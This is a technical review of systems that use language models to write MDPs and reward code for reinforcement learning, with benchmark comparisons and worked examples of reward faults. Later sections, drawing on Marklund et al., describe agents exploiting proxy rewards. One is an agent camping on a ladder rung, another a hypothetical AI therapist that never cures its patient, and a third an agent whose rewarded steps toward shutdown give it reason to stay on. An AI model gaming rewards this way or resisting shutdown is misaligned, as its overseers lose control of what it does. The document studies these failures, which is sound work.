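After many rounds, the error rate settles at or below β/(α + β). More rounds cannot lower this limit, because the process then breaks correct outputs as fast as it repairs wrong ones.

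An audit of 60 corrections on the Humanoid task, in which a two-legged robot has to walk, gives rough values for α and β. Each correction had seven checklist items, for a total of 420. Before correction, 204 items failed. The corrections fixed 130 of these, so α is about 0.64, and broke 30 of the 216 that had passed, so β is about 0.14. At these rates, repeated correction would reduce the share of failing items from 49 per cent to 25, then 19, and eventually to a limit of 0.14/0.78, or about 18 per cent.

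If all seven outputs kept an 18 per cent chance of error, the whole MDP would be right only a quarter of the time. Halving β would raise this to almost half. ARPG did much better, producing acceptable MDPs in 9 of 10 Humanoid trials in the main experiment. The audit covered single checklist items in outputs that the system had already flagged as doubtful, so its rates don't carry over to whole outputs. The paper also proves that ARPG's modelling succeeds more often than a baseline's, but the proof assumes that ARPG corrects errors better.

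The correction step ran in only 60 of 350 possible cases. In the others, the language model's confidence in its output was high enough to bypass the checklist, so the step could not catch any misreadings there. Nobody examined those outputs for errors afterwards.

### What A-LAMP achieved

Je-Gal, Yi and Lee ran A-LAMP, which uses GPT-4o, 20 times on each of five tasks and compared it with GPT-4o alone. The table shows, in order, how often the state, actions and reward were correct and complete, how often the code ran, and how often training produced a policy that met the task's objectives.

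| Task | A-LAMP without correction | A-LAMP with correction | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 | not reported | 1.00 / 0.75 / 0.45 |
| Mountain-car | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.75 | not reported | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.40 |
| Wireless | 0.90 / 0.80 / 0.40 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.90 / 0.20 |
| Drone delivery | 0.65 / 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.95 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 |
| Inventory | 1.00 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.65 / 0.05 / 0.05 |

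On drone delivery, A-LAMP with correction produced a working policy in 9 of 20 trials, against 2 for GPT-4o. But the correction step can ask a human expert when uncertainty remains, and the paper attributes the improvement partly to "minimal human intervention", so the fully automatic version is a fairer comparison. Over all five tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 52 of 100 trials with that version and in 24 alone. The much smaller Gemma 3 27B succeeded in 27 trials with A-LAMP's stages and in 14 alone. Splitting up the work therefore roughly doubled the success rate for both models.

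The types of failure, pooled across all the methods tested, varied by task. In the inventory task, 68 per cent of failed trials had a valid MDP but code that did not run. In the wireless task, 54 per cent had a valid MDP and working code, so they failed in training. In drone delivery, a quarter had code that ran but an invalid MDP.

### ARPG and the gap between running and meaning

Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues tested ARPG, using GPT-5.2, on five robot tasks in Isaac Lab, a toolkit for Nvidia's robot simulator, with ten trials per task. They compared it with GPT-5.2 alone, which could revise its code up to five times after seeing the errors, and with two general coding systems, OpenAI's Codex (also running GPT-5.2) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6). All four systems received the same task descriptions, robot files and simulator documentation. The rates are again for modelling,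 running code and successful policies.

| Task | ARPG | GPT-5.2 with revision | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 1.0 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.9 / 0.0 |
| Humanoid (two-legged walking) | 0.9 / 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 / 0.0 |
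| Reach (moving an arm to a target) | 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 0.3 |
| Lift (grasping and raising an object) | 1.0 / 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.9 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 / 0.0 |

Claude Code produced running code most often, in 47 of 50 trials compared with 44 for ARPG. But only 13 of its trials produced a successful policy, compared with 36 for ARPG. On Lift, its environments ran in nine out of ten trials, but none encoded the task acceptably. Debugging against error messages makes a program run, but these figures show that running is weak evidence that the program encodes the right task.

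Many ARPG trials still failed at the training stage. ARPG modelled the Lift task acceptably in every trial and produced running code in nine, but only four policies lifted the object and held it at its goal.

Two further experiments removed parts of ARPG. Without the correction step, modelling success fell from 0.9 to 0.3 on Humanoid and from 0.9 to 0.5 on Reach, and successful policies on Reach fell from nine to one. When the correction step was kept but all outputs were generated in parallel, modelling success fell to 0.1 on Humanoid and to zero on Reach and Lift. Code still ran in at least nine trials out of ten on every task. This supports the chain account, since outputs generated without access to the chosen variables can rely on different ones, and correcting each output separately doesn't make them consistent.

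### When the description contains less detail

Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues also removed the explicit objectives, constraints and reward-relevant variables from the Humanoid description. ARPG, running the older GPT-5.0, still produced acceptable MDPs in 8 of 10 trials. GPT-5.2 alone and Claude Code produced none. Codex improved from 1 acceptable MDP in 10 trials with the full description to 7 in 10 with the shortened one.

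The paper suggests that a short description lets a strong coding system rely on its prior knowledge of walking robots, while a long one adds details that distract it or are hard to reconcile. This is plausible, because Humanoid is a standard benchmark with customary settings. The scoring rules favor those settings. For instance, they require an episode of 16 to 20 seconds and a reward for moving along one particular axis of the simulator. A system that fills gaps with the usual choices will do well on this test, but it will fill them the same way for a user who wants something unusual.

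Most of ARPG's corrections in this experiment concerned the objective and the variables. The model had less trouble with physical limits, many of which it could infer from the robot's file.

### What the success rates measure

ARPG's modelling score is not an independent check on the encoding, because a trial counts as a modelling success if its trained policy passes the final test, whatever the MDP looks like. If the policy fails, a researcher who doesn't know which system produced the MDP checks it against a list of criteria, and the MDP must meet all that apply. On CartPole and Reach, ARPG's modelling score equals its policy score, so every modelling success on those tasks could be a trial whose policy passed the test.

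The criteria also test both faithfulness to the task and ease of learning. Lift has 18 criteria, and an MDP fails if it rewards a grasp only once it is complete, with no reward for getting closer. Such a reward might rank behaviours exactly as the user would but be slow to learn from. Claude Code's score of zero on Lift therefore means that every MDP failed at least one criterion, though some may still have defined the right task.

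The policy test is stronger evidence because it measures behaviour rather than reward. To pass, a Humanoid policy has to walk for 16 seconds at an average of at least half a metre per second, staying upright and not falling, in at least 16 of 20 episodes. This comes closer to testing whether the robot did the task described than A-LAMP's comparison with a greedy scheduler, which checked the policy only against its own encoding.

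One of ARPG's extra demonstrations has a similar strength. Managing a battery and electricity purchases for a year cost 148.72 in the demonstration, compared with 147.40 under a policy that an expert had designed. The comparison uses money spent, which is measured outside the reward function, and the expert had read the task separately.

With ten trials per task, the uncertainty is large. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0 to 28 per cent for 0 successes in 10, and 17 to 69 per cent for 4 in 10. Chance could explain ARPG's 4 to 1 lead over Codex in Humanoid policies, but it could not plausibly explain ARPG's lead across all five tasks. A single researcher did the grading, and the team that built ARPG set the criteria.

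### Problems with a known answer

A test can avoid some of these difficulties by using problems whose correct answer is a number. In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 132 textbook problems about decisions over time, described in business language. The model has to formulate each one and solve it with code. A wrong number usually means a wrong formulation, since standard methods solve these problems once the formulation is right.

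The best general model tested, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 59.1 per cent. A related model scored 95.9 per cent on a popular set of linear programming problems, which involve neither chance nor a sequence of events. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are out of date, but one of the mistakes shows how a small phrase can change an MDP.

In this problem, a warehouse has an "end-of-period capacity of 3 units". Each period, the owner decides how much to produce, and customers then buy 1 or 2 units with equal probability. Production costs 4 to set up and 1 per unit, storage costs 1 per unit left at the end, and the discount factor is 0.8. Customers always buy at least one unit before the period ends, so the warehouse can hold 4 units after production. Most of the leading models of the time set this post-production limit at 3.

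Both versions run and give sensible plans, so an owner who saw only the plan from the misreading would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Under the correct reading, the best plan is to raise the stock to 4 whenever it falls to 1 or 0, at an expected discounted cost of 28.05. Under the misreading, the best plan is to raise it to 3, at a cost of 29.07.

When Zhou and colleagues fixed demand at 2 units per period, several of the same models interpreted the phrase correctly, so they had failed only when they also had to reason about chance. A workflow that added step-by-step reasoning and similar examples helped here too, raising GPT-4o's score from 47.8 to 58.9 per cent on the easy problems and from 19.0 to 38.1 per cent on the hard ones.

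### Building the process from logical rules

In *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications*, Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025) ask a language model for rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, rather than a complete simulator. The rules give the starting state, the conditions under which each action is possible, the effects of each action with their probabilities, and the rewards. An ordinary program then applies every possible action to every state it reaches until it finds no new states. This produces a complete MDP, and a solver called Storm computes its best policy without trial-and-error learning, which avoids the risk of training failing.

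The language model sorts the user's wishes into two types of reward. In one scenario, a robot offers blocks to a person building pillars, and its instruction is "Build the pillars by layers, while maximizing the user's freedom". The model treats building by layers as a necessary condition, so if two pillars differ in height by more than one block, the robot receives a large fixed penalty and no other reward. It treats freedom as a sufficient condition, which earns a bonus when the blocks on the tray differ from one another. Variety on a tray is only one way to interpret a person's freedom, but because this interpretation is written as a rule, someone can inspect and reject it.

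Saccon and colleagues tested 15 scenarios across three kinds of task. GPT-4o made a few small errors, such as writing "ball3" instead of "ball3_position", and GPT-5-mini made none. These are good results, but the prompts included worked examples for some of the tasks, and the largest MDP had only 2,027 states. Increasing the number of pillars from three to five raised the number of states from 64 to 1,024 and made one step of the construction about a thousand times slower.

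The method cannot detect errors automatically, so a human operator checks the rules. An expert has to supply the probabilities of actions because the language model cannot infer them. The program treats all possible placements of a block as equally likely. If a person takes a certain block with probability 0.75 and could put it on either of two pillars, the program gives each pillar 0.375, although a real person may prefer the nearer one.

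Finally, the user chooses whether Storm should maximise the chance of finishing or optimise the reward. In the first pillar test, the policy that maximised the chance of finishing offered repeated blocks more than three-quarters of the time, while the policy that optimised the reward offered more varied sets. If the user chooses the wrong objective, the robot does not act on the request for freedom, even though the rules include it.

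### Words that models read differently

Words like "freedom" and "efficiently" have no single correct interpretation, and a language model can interpret them differently from a person. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, developed a way to find these differences. For each word, they measured how adding it to a prompt changes the model's output and represented the change as a vector, so words with similar vectors have similar effects on the model. They then asked people which pairs of words should have similar effects and looked for pairs where people's answers didn't match the vectors.

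They found two kinds of mismatch. An unexpected side effect occurs when a word adds something the user didn't ask for. When Llama 3 8B was asked to write an "enthusiastic" article, the result was more dishonest than its ordinary version 97 per cent of the time. One such article, about the James Webb Space Telescope, announced water vapour on Mars as a mind-boggling new finding. An inadequate update occurs when a word doesn't have an effect the user would expect, for instance if asking for a "thorough" text doesn't make it more detailed. Side effects were easier to find and more consistent.

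The study tested small, now old models on writing and editing tasks and used GPT-4 to judge most of the outputs, so it doesn't show how often a modern model misreads a word when it writes an MDP. But it suggests that a second prompt to the same model is a weak safeguard. Jones and colleagues point out that an AI judge might accept a dishonest text as enthusiastic. Similarly, a model that takes "efficiently" to mean "with the least energy" would probably approve a reward based on that reading.

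They suggest replacing a word that has bad side effects with a safer one, such as "energetic" for "enthusiastic". A number can also replace such a word in a task description. "Deliver every package, and use less energy only if all of them still arrive" leaves the drone's designer, human or not, much less to interpret than "efficiently".

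## How a program that runs can still encode the wrong task

Even a precise description can lead to a faulty encoding, and the fault can be in any part of the MDP. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues published excerpts from encodings by Codex and Claude Code that ran without errors but failed the tests of modelling or behaviour. They chose the excerpts by hand as typical cases, so these show what kinds of fault occur but not how often.

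The paper argues that an environment can run without being "learnable or semantically aligned", a phrase that combines two different problems. If even a learner that maximized reward perfectly would fail to do the task described, the environment encodes the wrong task. If a perfect learner would do the task but a real one doesn't, the problem is a failure of learning.

### Numbers that stand for the wrong quantity

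In the Ant task, a four-legged robot must walk along a fixed axis of the simulated world. One Codex encoding gave the robot its velocity in the body frame (relative to the direction it faces) but based the reward on velocity along the fixed axis, without specifying how to convert one into the other. The Isaac Lab documentation page *omni.isaac.lab.envs.mdp* lists a separate function for each velocity. Both velocities describe the same motion, so a program that uses the wrong one still runs.

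If the robot turns 60 degrees away from the axis and walks straight ahead at 1 metre per second, it moves along the axis at only 0.5 metres per second. Its forward velocity in the body frame is still 1 metre per second. If the program uses the body-frame velocity, a robot walking in circles earns as much for forward motion as one walking along the axis at the same speed. This error could be hard to notice because the encoding also rewards the robot for facing the right way, so walking along the axis remains the best policy. The error affects only how the reward ranks robots that steer badly.

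The program might instead compute the reward correctly but leave the heading out of the robot's observations, so the robot cannot tell which way to turn. The paper's usual label for frame errors, numerical calibration, fits poorly here because changing the weights cannot turn forward speed into progress along an axis.

The paper's criteria for the Reach task guard against a similar mistake. Simulators often describe an orientation with a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and the quaternions q and −q stand for the same orientation. A reward based on the plain distance between the gripper's quaternion and the target's could therefore give the largest possible error to a perfectly aligned gripper.

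A-LAMP's wireless encoding has a more serious problem of this kind. Shannon's formula needs power, channel gain and noise on linear scales, but Je-Gal, Yi and Lee published a formula that combines power in milliwatts with gain and noise on logarithmic scales. If a program used these numbers without converting them, the minus signs of the gain and noise would cancel. The formula would then give about 53 megabits per second for the weakest permitted channel and 46 for the strongest, instead of about 4 and 81, so the best policy would always serve the user with the worst reception.

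The program may well have converted the units, but if it and the greedy scheduler used the same formula, comparing them could not show whether it did.

Observation code also caused many of the errors that stopped ARPG's programs. The system had to correct this code 13 times on Reach and 9 times on Lift, the two robot-arm tasks. Error messages helped to locate those mistakes, but a confusion of frames or units produces no such message.

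### Endings that treat recovery as failure

In one Codex encoding of the Humanoid task, the penalties and the termination condition overlap. Let z be the height of the robot's base in metres:

- Penalty: 3.0 × max(1.10 − z, 0), plus 2.0 for every contact of more than 1 newton by a part other than a foot.
- End of episode: z below 0.85, or any such contact of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

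Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues object that this encoding can treat crouching, brushing against something or trying to recover from a stumble as a final failure. Their summary of the task sets the limit for a fall at 0.6 metres, so a robot that dips to 0.7 metres and gets up again has not fallen, but the encoding still ends the episode.

A robot that walks upright breaks neither rule, so the best policy is probably still the intended one. But the encoding ranks some imperfect policies wrongly, because a deep stumble counts the same as a complete fall. It also makes learning harder, since the agent never experiences what happens after the stumble and so cannot practise recovering. This matters more because each episode starts from a random pose and velocity.

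The paper's criteria allow any height limit of at least 0.6 metres, so 0.85 passes even though it contradicts the task summary. The encoding is more likely to fail on its contact rule, because another criterion rules out MDPs in which minor contact always ends the episode, a feature that makes learning difficult.

In several Claude Code encodings of Lift, the reward depends on how far the object has risen from its starting height, but the episode ends when the object's absolute height falls below a fixed limit. That limit was −0.05, 0.25 or 0.32 metres in different runs, and the encodings did not specify where zero was. The benchmark's own limit of −0.05 suggests that the tabletop is near zero. If so, an object lying on the table is already below 0.25, and the episode would end immediately whatever the robot did. If heights were measured from the floor and the table stood 0.3 metres high,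 0.25 would be a sensible limit, but the object could never fall below −0.05.

Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues accept that an absolute limit can work and object only to the missing reference point. Without one, the written MDP leaves the task ambiguous, and the outcome depends on the program. Even a clear reference point can be wrong for the terrain. Isaac Lab has a built-in rule that ends an episode when the robot falls below a minimum height, but it measures height in the world frame and supports only flat ground. A robot standing upright in a half-metre hollow would register as half a metre lower than on the surrounding ground.

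### Wrong rules that never took effect

Some errors appear only in the written formulation. For cart-pole, A-LAMP produced a constraint against moving left, which contradicts the task description, in which the cart moves both ways. It also produced a constraint against negative positions. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for a standard simulator of this task, describes starting positions and velocities drawn at random from −0.05 to 0.05, so only about a quarter of episodes would begin with both values non-negative, as the constraints require.

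Another constraint sets the cart's acceleration to −k times the pole's angular velocity whenever the pole is nearly upright. This is a strategy rather than a limit on what the cart can do, and it leaves the agent no choice in the states where it should spend most of its time. With a positive k and the usual sign convention, it is also a bad strategy, because it accelerates the cart away from the side to which the pole is falling.

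The trial still succeeded because A-LAMP's program ran on Gymnasium's simulator, which allows pushes in both directions. That simulator ends the episode only when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or time runs out. A-LAMP's output also included an instruction to satisfy the constraints at every step, so a custom simulator that followed it would have contained the same errors.

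The mountain-car output did require a custom simulator. One of its constraints limits the car's speed to what the engine can add in a single time step, although the task requires building up speed over many steps. Another sets the goal's position by adding a hill's height to a horizontal distance. Training still produced a competitive policy, so the program presumably ignored at least the speed limit.

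In both cases, the written MDP defines the wrong task, although the program implements the right one. Je-Gal, Yi and Lee count the readable intermediate outputs as an advantage because experts can inspect them. But an expert who inspected the written MDP in these cases would be studying a different problem from the one the agent solved, so the MDP and the program need separate checks.

The inventory output contains a disagreement that would matter more. Its objective subtracts the fixed cost of an order in every period, while its reward subtracts it only when the shop places an order. For the first item, an order costs 20, storage costs 0.50 per unit per period, and customers buy 8 units per period on average. If they always bought exactly 8, ordering every period would cost 20 per period in fixed costs. Ordering enough for three periods at a time would cost 10.67 per period, including storage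 for units left at the end of each period. Under the objective's formula, however, ordering less often saves nothing, so the best plan is to order every period.

The agent learns from the reward, which uses the sensible version. The reward also includes a penalty for lost sales, but neither the description nor the parameter list gives its size. Whoever writes the program has to invent a number, which determines how much spare stock is worth keeping.

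### A reward for walking that also pays for standing still

Claude Code wrote this reward for the Ant:

r = 2.0·v·h·u + 0.8·u + 0.5·h + 0.4·z − 0.30·|v_y| − 0.50·|v_z| − 0.40·j − 4.0·p − 5.0·e

Here v is forward speed, counted as zero if the robot moves backwards. The scores h, u and z measure heading, uprightness and height, and presumably run from 0 to 1. The penalties apply to sideways speed v_y, vertical speed v_z, jumping j and a low body p. The variable e is 1 if the episode ends early.

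The main term multiplies speed by heading and uprightness, so a low value of either removes most of the reward for moving. The table gives the reward per step before penalties, assuming a height score of 1.

| Behaviour | Speed (m/s) | Heading and uprightness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still, upright and facing the right way | 0 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Walking clumsily | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Walking well | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |

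A robot that has learned to stand therefore loses reward when it takes its first clumsy steps. If both gates have the value g, walking earns more than standing only at speeds above

0.65(1 − g)/g²

At g = 0.5, the threshold is 1.3 metres per second, which is fast for a robot that can barely walk. If the main term were 2.0·v, without the gates, the threshold would be 0.65(1 − g), or about 0.33 metres per second. Even the clumsy walk in the table would then score higher than standing.

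Falling also reduces the robot's return by much more than the explicit penalty of 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever gives a return of 170, and a robot that falls loses that too. Walking well forever gives 370, and walking well remains better than standing unless the robot falls more often than about once every 87 steps. The best policy under this encoding therefore walks, as the user wanted, so the failure lies more in how the robot learns than in what the reward encodes.

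Older experiments support this explanation. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) used standard walking tasks that give a constant bonus for every step without a fall. Training often produced policies that made the simulated robots stand still for a thousand steps. The paper calls these "likely local optima", meaning policies that no small change would improve, even though a much better one exists.

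Removing the bonus does not fully solve the problem. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker and excluded the bonus when scoring the results. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin. Training got stuck on falling forward when the bonus was too small and on standing still when it was too large.

Claude Code's Humanoid reward has the same structure as its Ant reward. Standing earns 2.3 per step, which is more than a clumsy walk (about 1.8) but less than a good one (about 5). The Humanoid reward that Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues print from ARPG gives credit for forward speed directly and subtracts penalties for poor heading, posture and drift. Standing upright earns nothing, so even slow progress scores better than standing if it is steady enough. However, if the penalties outweigh the credit for speed, a robot may do better by falling early and ending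 the episode. ARPG had more success on this task than Claude Code, but the two encodings differ in many ways. The paper does not report retraining with only the gates removed, which would test the explanation directly.

A Claude Code reward for Lift has a different kind of gate. It gives the robot up to 1 per step when the gripper is within 10 centimetres of the object and its fingers are about 4 centimetres apart. Rewards for raising the object begin only once a yes-or-no test detects a grasp. The robot then receives about 3.7 per step for holding the object 5 centimetres up, so the best policy lifts it. But a robot that hovers beside the object can receive 1 per step without grasping it, and these terms don't increase as it gets closer to a grasp.

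This reward may also encode the wrong task. A policy passes the final test only if it holds the object within 5 centimetres of a goal position, but the printed success term depends only on height. If no other term depends on the goal position, a robot can earn full reward while holding the object in the wrong place. A reward with this error could still meet the paper's modelling criteria, because they allow an explicit target height of 4 centimetres above the table.

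### What the label "semantically misaligned" covers

Under the criteria for Ant and Humanoid, an MDP fails if it rewards forward progress only through gates. The Ant reward therefore counts as a modelling failure, even though a perfect learner would walk. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues concede that the failure is partly one of numerical calibration, but argue that it is also a formulation error because the encoding does not reward the main objective directly.

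That is a sensible rule for writing rewards that agents can learn from, but it makes the label cover more than differences in meaning between two tasks. The distinction matters because these problems need different repairs. An engineer can remove the Ant's gates without asking the user, because everyone agrees on what the robot should do. For the Humanoid's height limit, the engineer has to compare the limit with the description, and for a missing goal position, they have to write a new reward.

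### Rewarding a means as if it were the goal

Staying upright is a means to walking, and the Ant task rewards it separately without changing which policy is best. In other tasks, even a small reward for a means can make the highest-scoring policy useless for the intended goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this for a simple example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish terminal goals, which matter in themselves, from instrumental goals, which matter only because they lead to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it but want to be healthy. An assistant that assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when she might prefer a healthier ice cream.

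Their MDP has three states and two actions:

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental | −1 | Reaches the terminal state | Remains |
| Terminal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

M is large and ε is small, so the goal is valuable but the agent has to wait a long time between visits. The paper compares policies by long-run average reward per step instead of discounted return.

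An agent that always moves spends 1/ε steps in the common state on average, then one step in each of the others. Each round earns M − 1, so the average reward is

(M − 1)/(1/ε + 2)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this average is 99/102, or about 0.97, which is the best possible. The worst possible is −1, which an agent gets by entering the instrumental state and never leaving.

Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent and gives the instrumental state a reward of b instead of −1. Staying there earns b at every step, and going round earns an average of (M + b)/(1/ε + 2). For a positive b, staying is better when

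b > εM/(1 + ε)

With the same numbers, the threshold is about 0.99. At b = 0.9, the best policy still goes round and collects a true reward of 0.97 per step, the highest possible. At b = 1, which is one-hundredth of the goal's reward, the best policy stays in the instrumental state forever, and its true average falls to −1, the lowest possible.

The drop is sudden because of how policies divide their time. A policy's average reward is the sum of the three states' rewards, each weighted by the share of time the agent spends in that state. One of three policies is always optimal: staying in the common state, staying in the instrumental state, or cycling through the states. An agent that cycles spends 98 per cent of its time in the common state and only about 1 per cent at the goal. Even a large reward at the goal adds little to its average, so a small change in another state's reward can make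 a different policy optimal.

Marklund and colleagues focus mainly on reward functions that conflate reward with value. A state's value measures how good the agent's prospects are from there if it acts optimally. If the value of the common state is set to 0, the instrumental state has a value of about 97 and the terminal state about 99. The instrumental state is nearly as valuable as the goal, even though the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for being there.

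They define a proxy reward r̂ as conflating the true reward r with the value V if, apart from its scale and offset,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. In the example with M = 100, the proxy reward for the instrumental state is −(1 − β) + 97β. It passes the threshold when β is only about 0.02, so a reward that is 98 per cent correct by this measure still leads to the worst outcome.

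Their first theorem generalises this result. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which for β = 0.1 means ε below 0.033 and M above 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary, as the smaller example shows.

Such a mixture can arise when a designer adds rewards for intermediate steps by hand. It can also arise when a program learns the reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that a person prefers the clip with more reward in it. But people also consider where each clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues model the probability of choosing clip A over clip B as

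σ(R_A + V_A − R_B − V_B)

where R is the reward earned during the clip, V is the value of its final state, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If each clip lasts one step and both start in the same state, the R terms are equal and cancel. The choices then reveal only value, and the standard method treats it as reward.

With unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example, this produces the worst outcome for any ε if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value function, which may still contain enough of the value function to cause harm.

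Rewarding an agent for the value of its state is harmful because it rewards the agent repeatedly for being in a promising state. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding only changes in how promising the state is, and subtracting reward when the agent returns to a less promising one. Another approach rewards each action by its advantage, which measures how far the action falls short of the best one available. Marklund and colleagues note that the exact advantage preserves the best policy, but that agents in earlier experiments did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

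The closest real example comes from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to use a ladder to get a key. In an earlier experiment with a reward learned from human feedback, the agent stayed on the ladder's top rung. It kept receiving reward there, whereas finishing the level ended the game and all further reward.

The paper also gives the example of an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, the patient first resists a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts might reward each short success. A cured patient leaves and the reward stops, so the highest-reward policy could be to repeat the first exercise forever. Similarly, if the user wants an agent to shut down, rewarding steps towards shutdown could give it a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

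These last two cases are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real rewards. Their account of when to worry is easier to apply to other problems. They see cause for concern when the agent can rarely return to a valuable goal but can easily repeat a step on the way that is promising but worth little in itself.

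Claude Code's Lift reward shows how the termination condition can create that situation. With the reward as written, the robot can hold the object up and collect the full reward at every step, so the smaller rewards for getting ready don't distort the best policy. If a designer ended the episode as soon as the object rose above 4 centimetres, the robot would receive at most 4 for finishing, and only once. The best policy would then be to grip the object and hold it just below that height, collecting about 1.6 per step for as long as the episode lasted.

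## When the person and the simulator assume different worlds

A reward without the faults described so far can still produce the wrong behaviour if the person who chose it was mistaken about the world. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a small example. An agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the agent in the safe state but mixes up the two switches. The supervisor therefore rewards the wrong press, and an agent that learns perfectly ends up in the unsafe state.

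The example also shows that the idea of a faithful encoding, one that ranks behaviours as the person would, is ambiguous. The supervisor prefers one switch to the other and also prefers safety to danger, and in the real world these preferences conflict. Mechergui and Sreedharan give priority to the preference about outcomes. They treat a reward as the person's attempt to bring about certain results, much as Abel and colleagues treat it as a way of expressing a task.

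### From expectations to a reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan use "domain" to mean everything in an MDP except the reward. The human domain describes what the person believes about the task, and the robot domain describes the world the agent actually acts in. In their basic version, the two domains have the same states and starting state but can differ in actions, transition probabilities and discount factor.

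The person's wishes form an expectation set. Each expectation constrains how often the agent visits certain states, measured by discounted visit counts. "Never enter the unsafe state" means a frequency of zero, and "reach the safe state" means a frequency above zero. People don't think in these terms, but the notation can represent many things they want. The paper also considers why a person would write a reward instead of listing their expectations. The full list may be far longer than a few lines of reward code, and the person would leave out anything they thought impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

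The remaining component is the human's planning function. Given a domain and a reward, it returns the policies the person thinks the agent might adopt. The person may be wrong about this too, for instance by overlooking a shortcut that the agent will find.

The paper then defines three terms:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy the person thinks the agent might adopt meets all the expectations in the human domain.
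- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the robot domain breaks an expectation there.
- A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all the expectations in the robot domain.

An expectation-aligned policy does not have to maximise the reward the person wrote. In the two-switch case it cannot do so, because the written reward favours the wrong switch.

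### Why no reward works in both worlds

The supervisor believes that switch A leads to safety, but switch B actually does. Let a be the reward for pressing A and b the reward for pressing B. The agent takes no further actions after pressing a switch, so it receives no further reward.

The reward looks right to the supervisor only if a > b. If a and b were equal, pressing B would also be optimal, and the supervisor would expect that to end badly. But if a > b, the real agent presses A and reaches the unsafe state. The wanted outcome requires b > a, which the supervisor would reject as a mistake, so no values of a and b both look right to the supervisor and produce the wanted outcome.

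This is the proof of the paper's Theorem 1, which states that for some pairs of domains and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The theorem holds even if the supervisor expects only some of the optimal policies. A supervisor who assumes that the agent breaks ties in favour of A would accept a = b, but pressing A would still be an optimal policy in the real world, so the reward would still be misspecified.

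The proof relies on the paper's formal setting, where a reward depends only on the current state and action. The agent takes no action in an end state, so only the switch presses can earn a reward. If the reward can also depend on the next state, a reward of 1 for arriving in the safe state looks right to the supervisor and leads the real agent to press B. The paper's experiments attach rewards to states. The example therefore supports the narrower lesson that a reward for an action often fails when there is a false belief about how to achieve the outcome, though a reward for the outcome itself can still work.

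### Working back from the reward to the expectations

If the robot knows which world the person had in mind, it can use the written reward as a clue to what they expected. Mechergui and Sreedharan develop an algorithm for the case where the robot knows that world exactly, the person expects optimal behaviour, and every expectation is a state to avoid or reach.

The person accepted the reward because every optimal policy in their imagined world meets their expectations. The forbidden states must therefore be among those that none of these policies visits, and the goals among those that all of them visit. Both sets also include many states the person doesn't care about.

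People often reward steps they think will help, and they may give no reward to something they consider inevitable. Looking for states with very high or very low rewards can therefore be misleading, even if it seems simpler.

Linear programs produce the lists. Their variables x(s, a) are the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes action a in state s. For any policy, these frequencies satisfy

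Σₐ x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s)

where δ is 1 for the starting state s₀ and 0 for any other, the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′, and T is the probability of moving from s′ to s. In other words, visits to a state come either from starting there or from arriving there.

To test whether a state sᵢ might be forbidden, the program uses the person's transition probabilities and maximises

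Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) + α Σₐ x(sᵢ, a)

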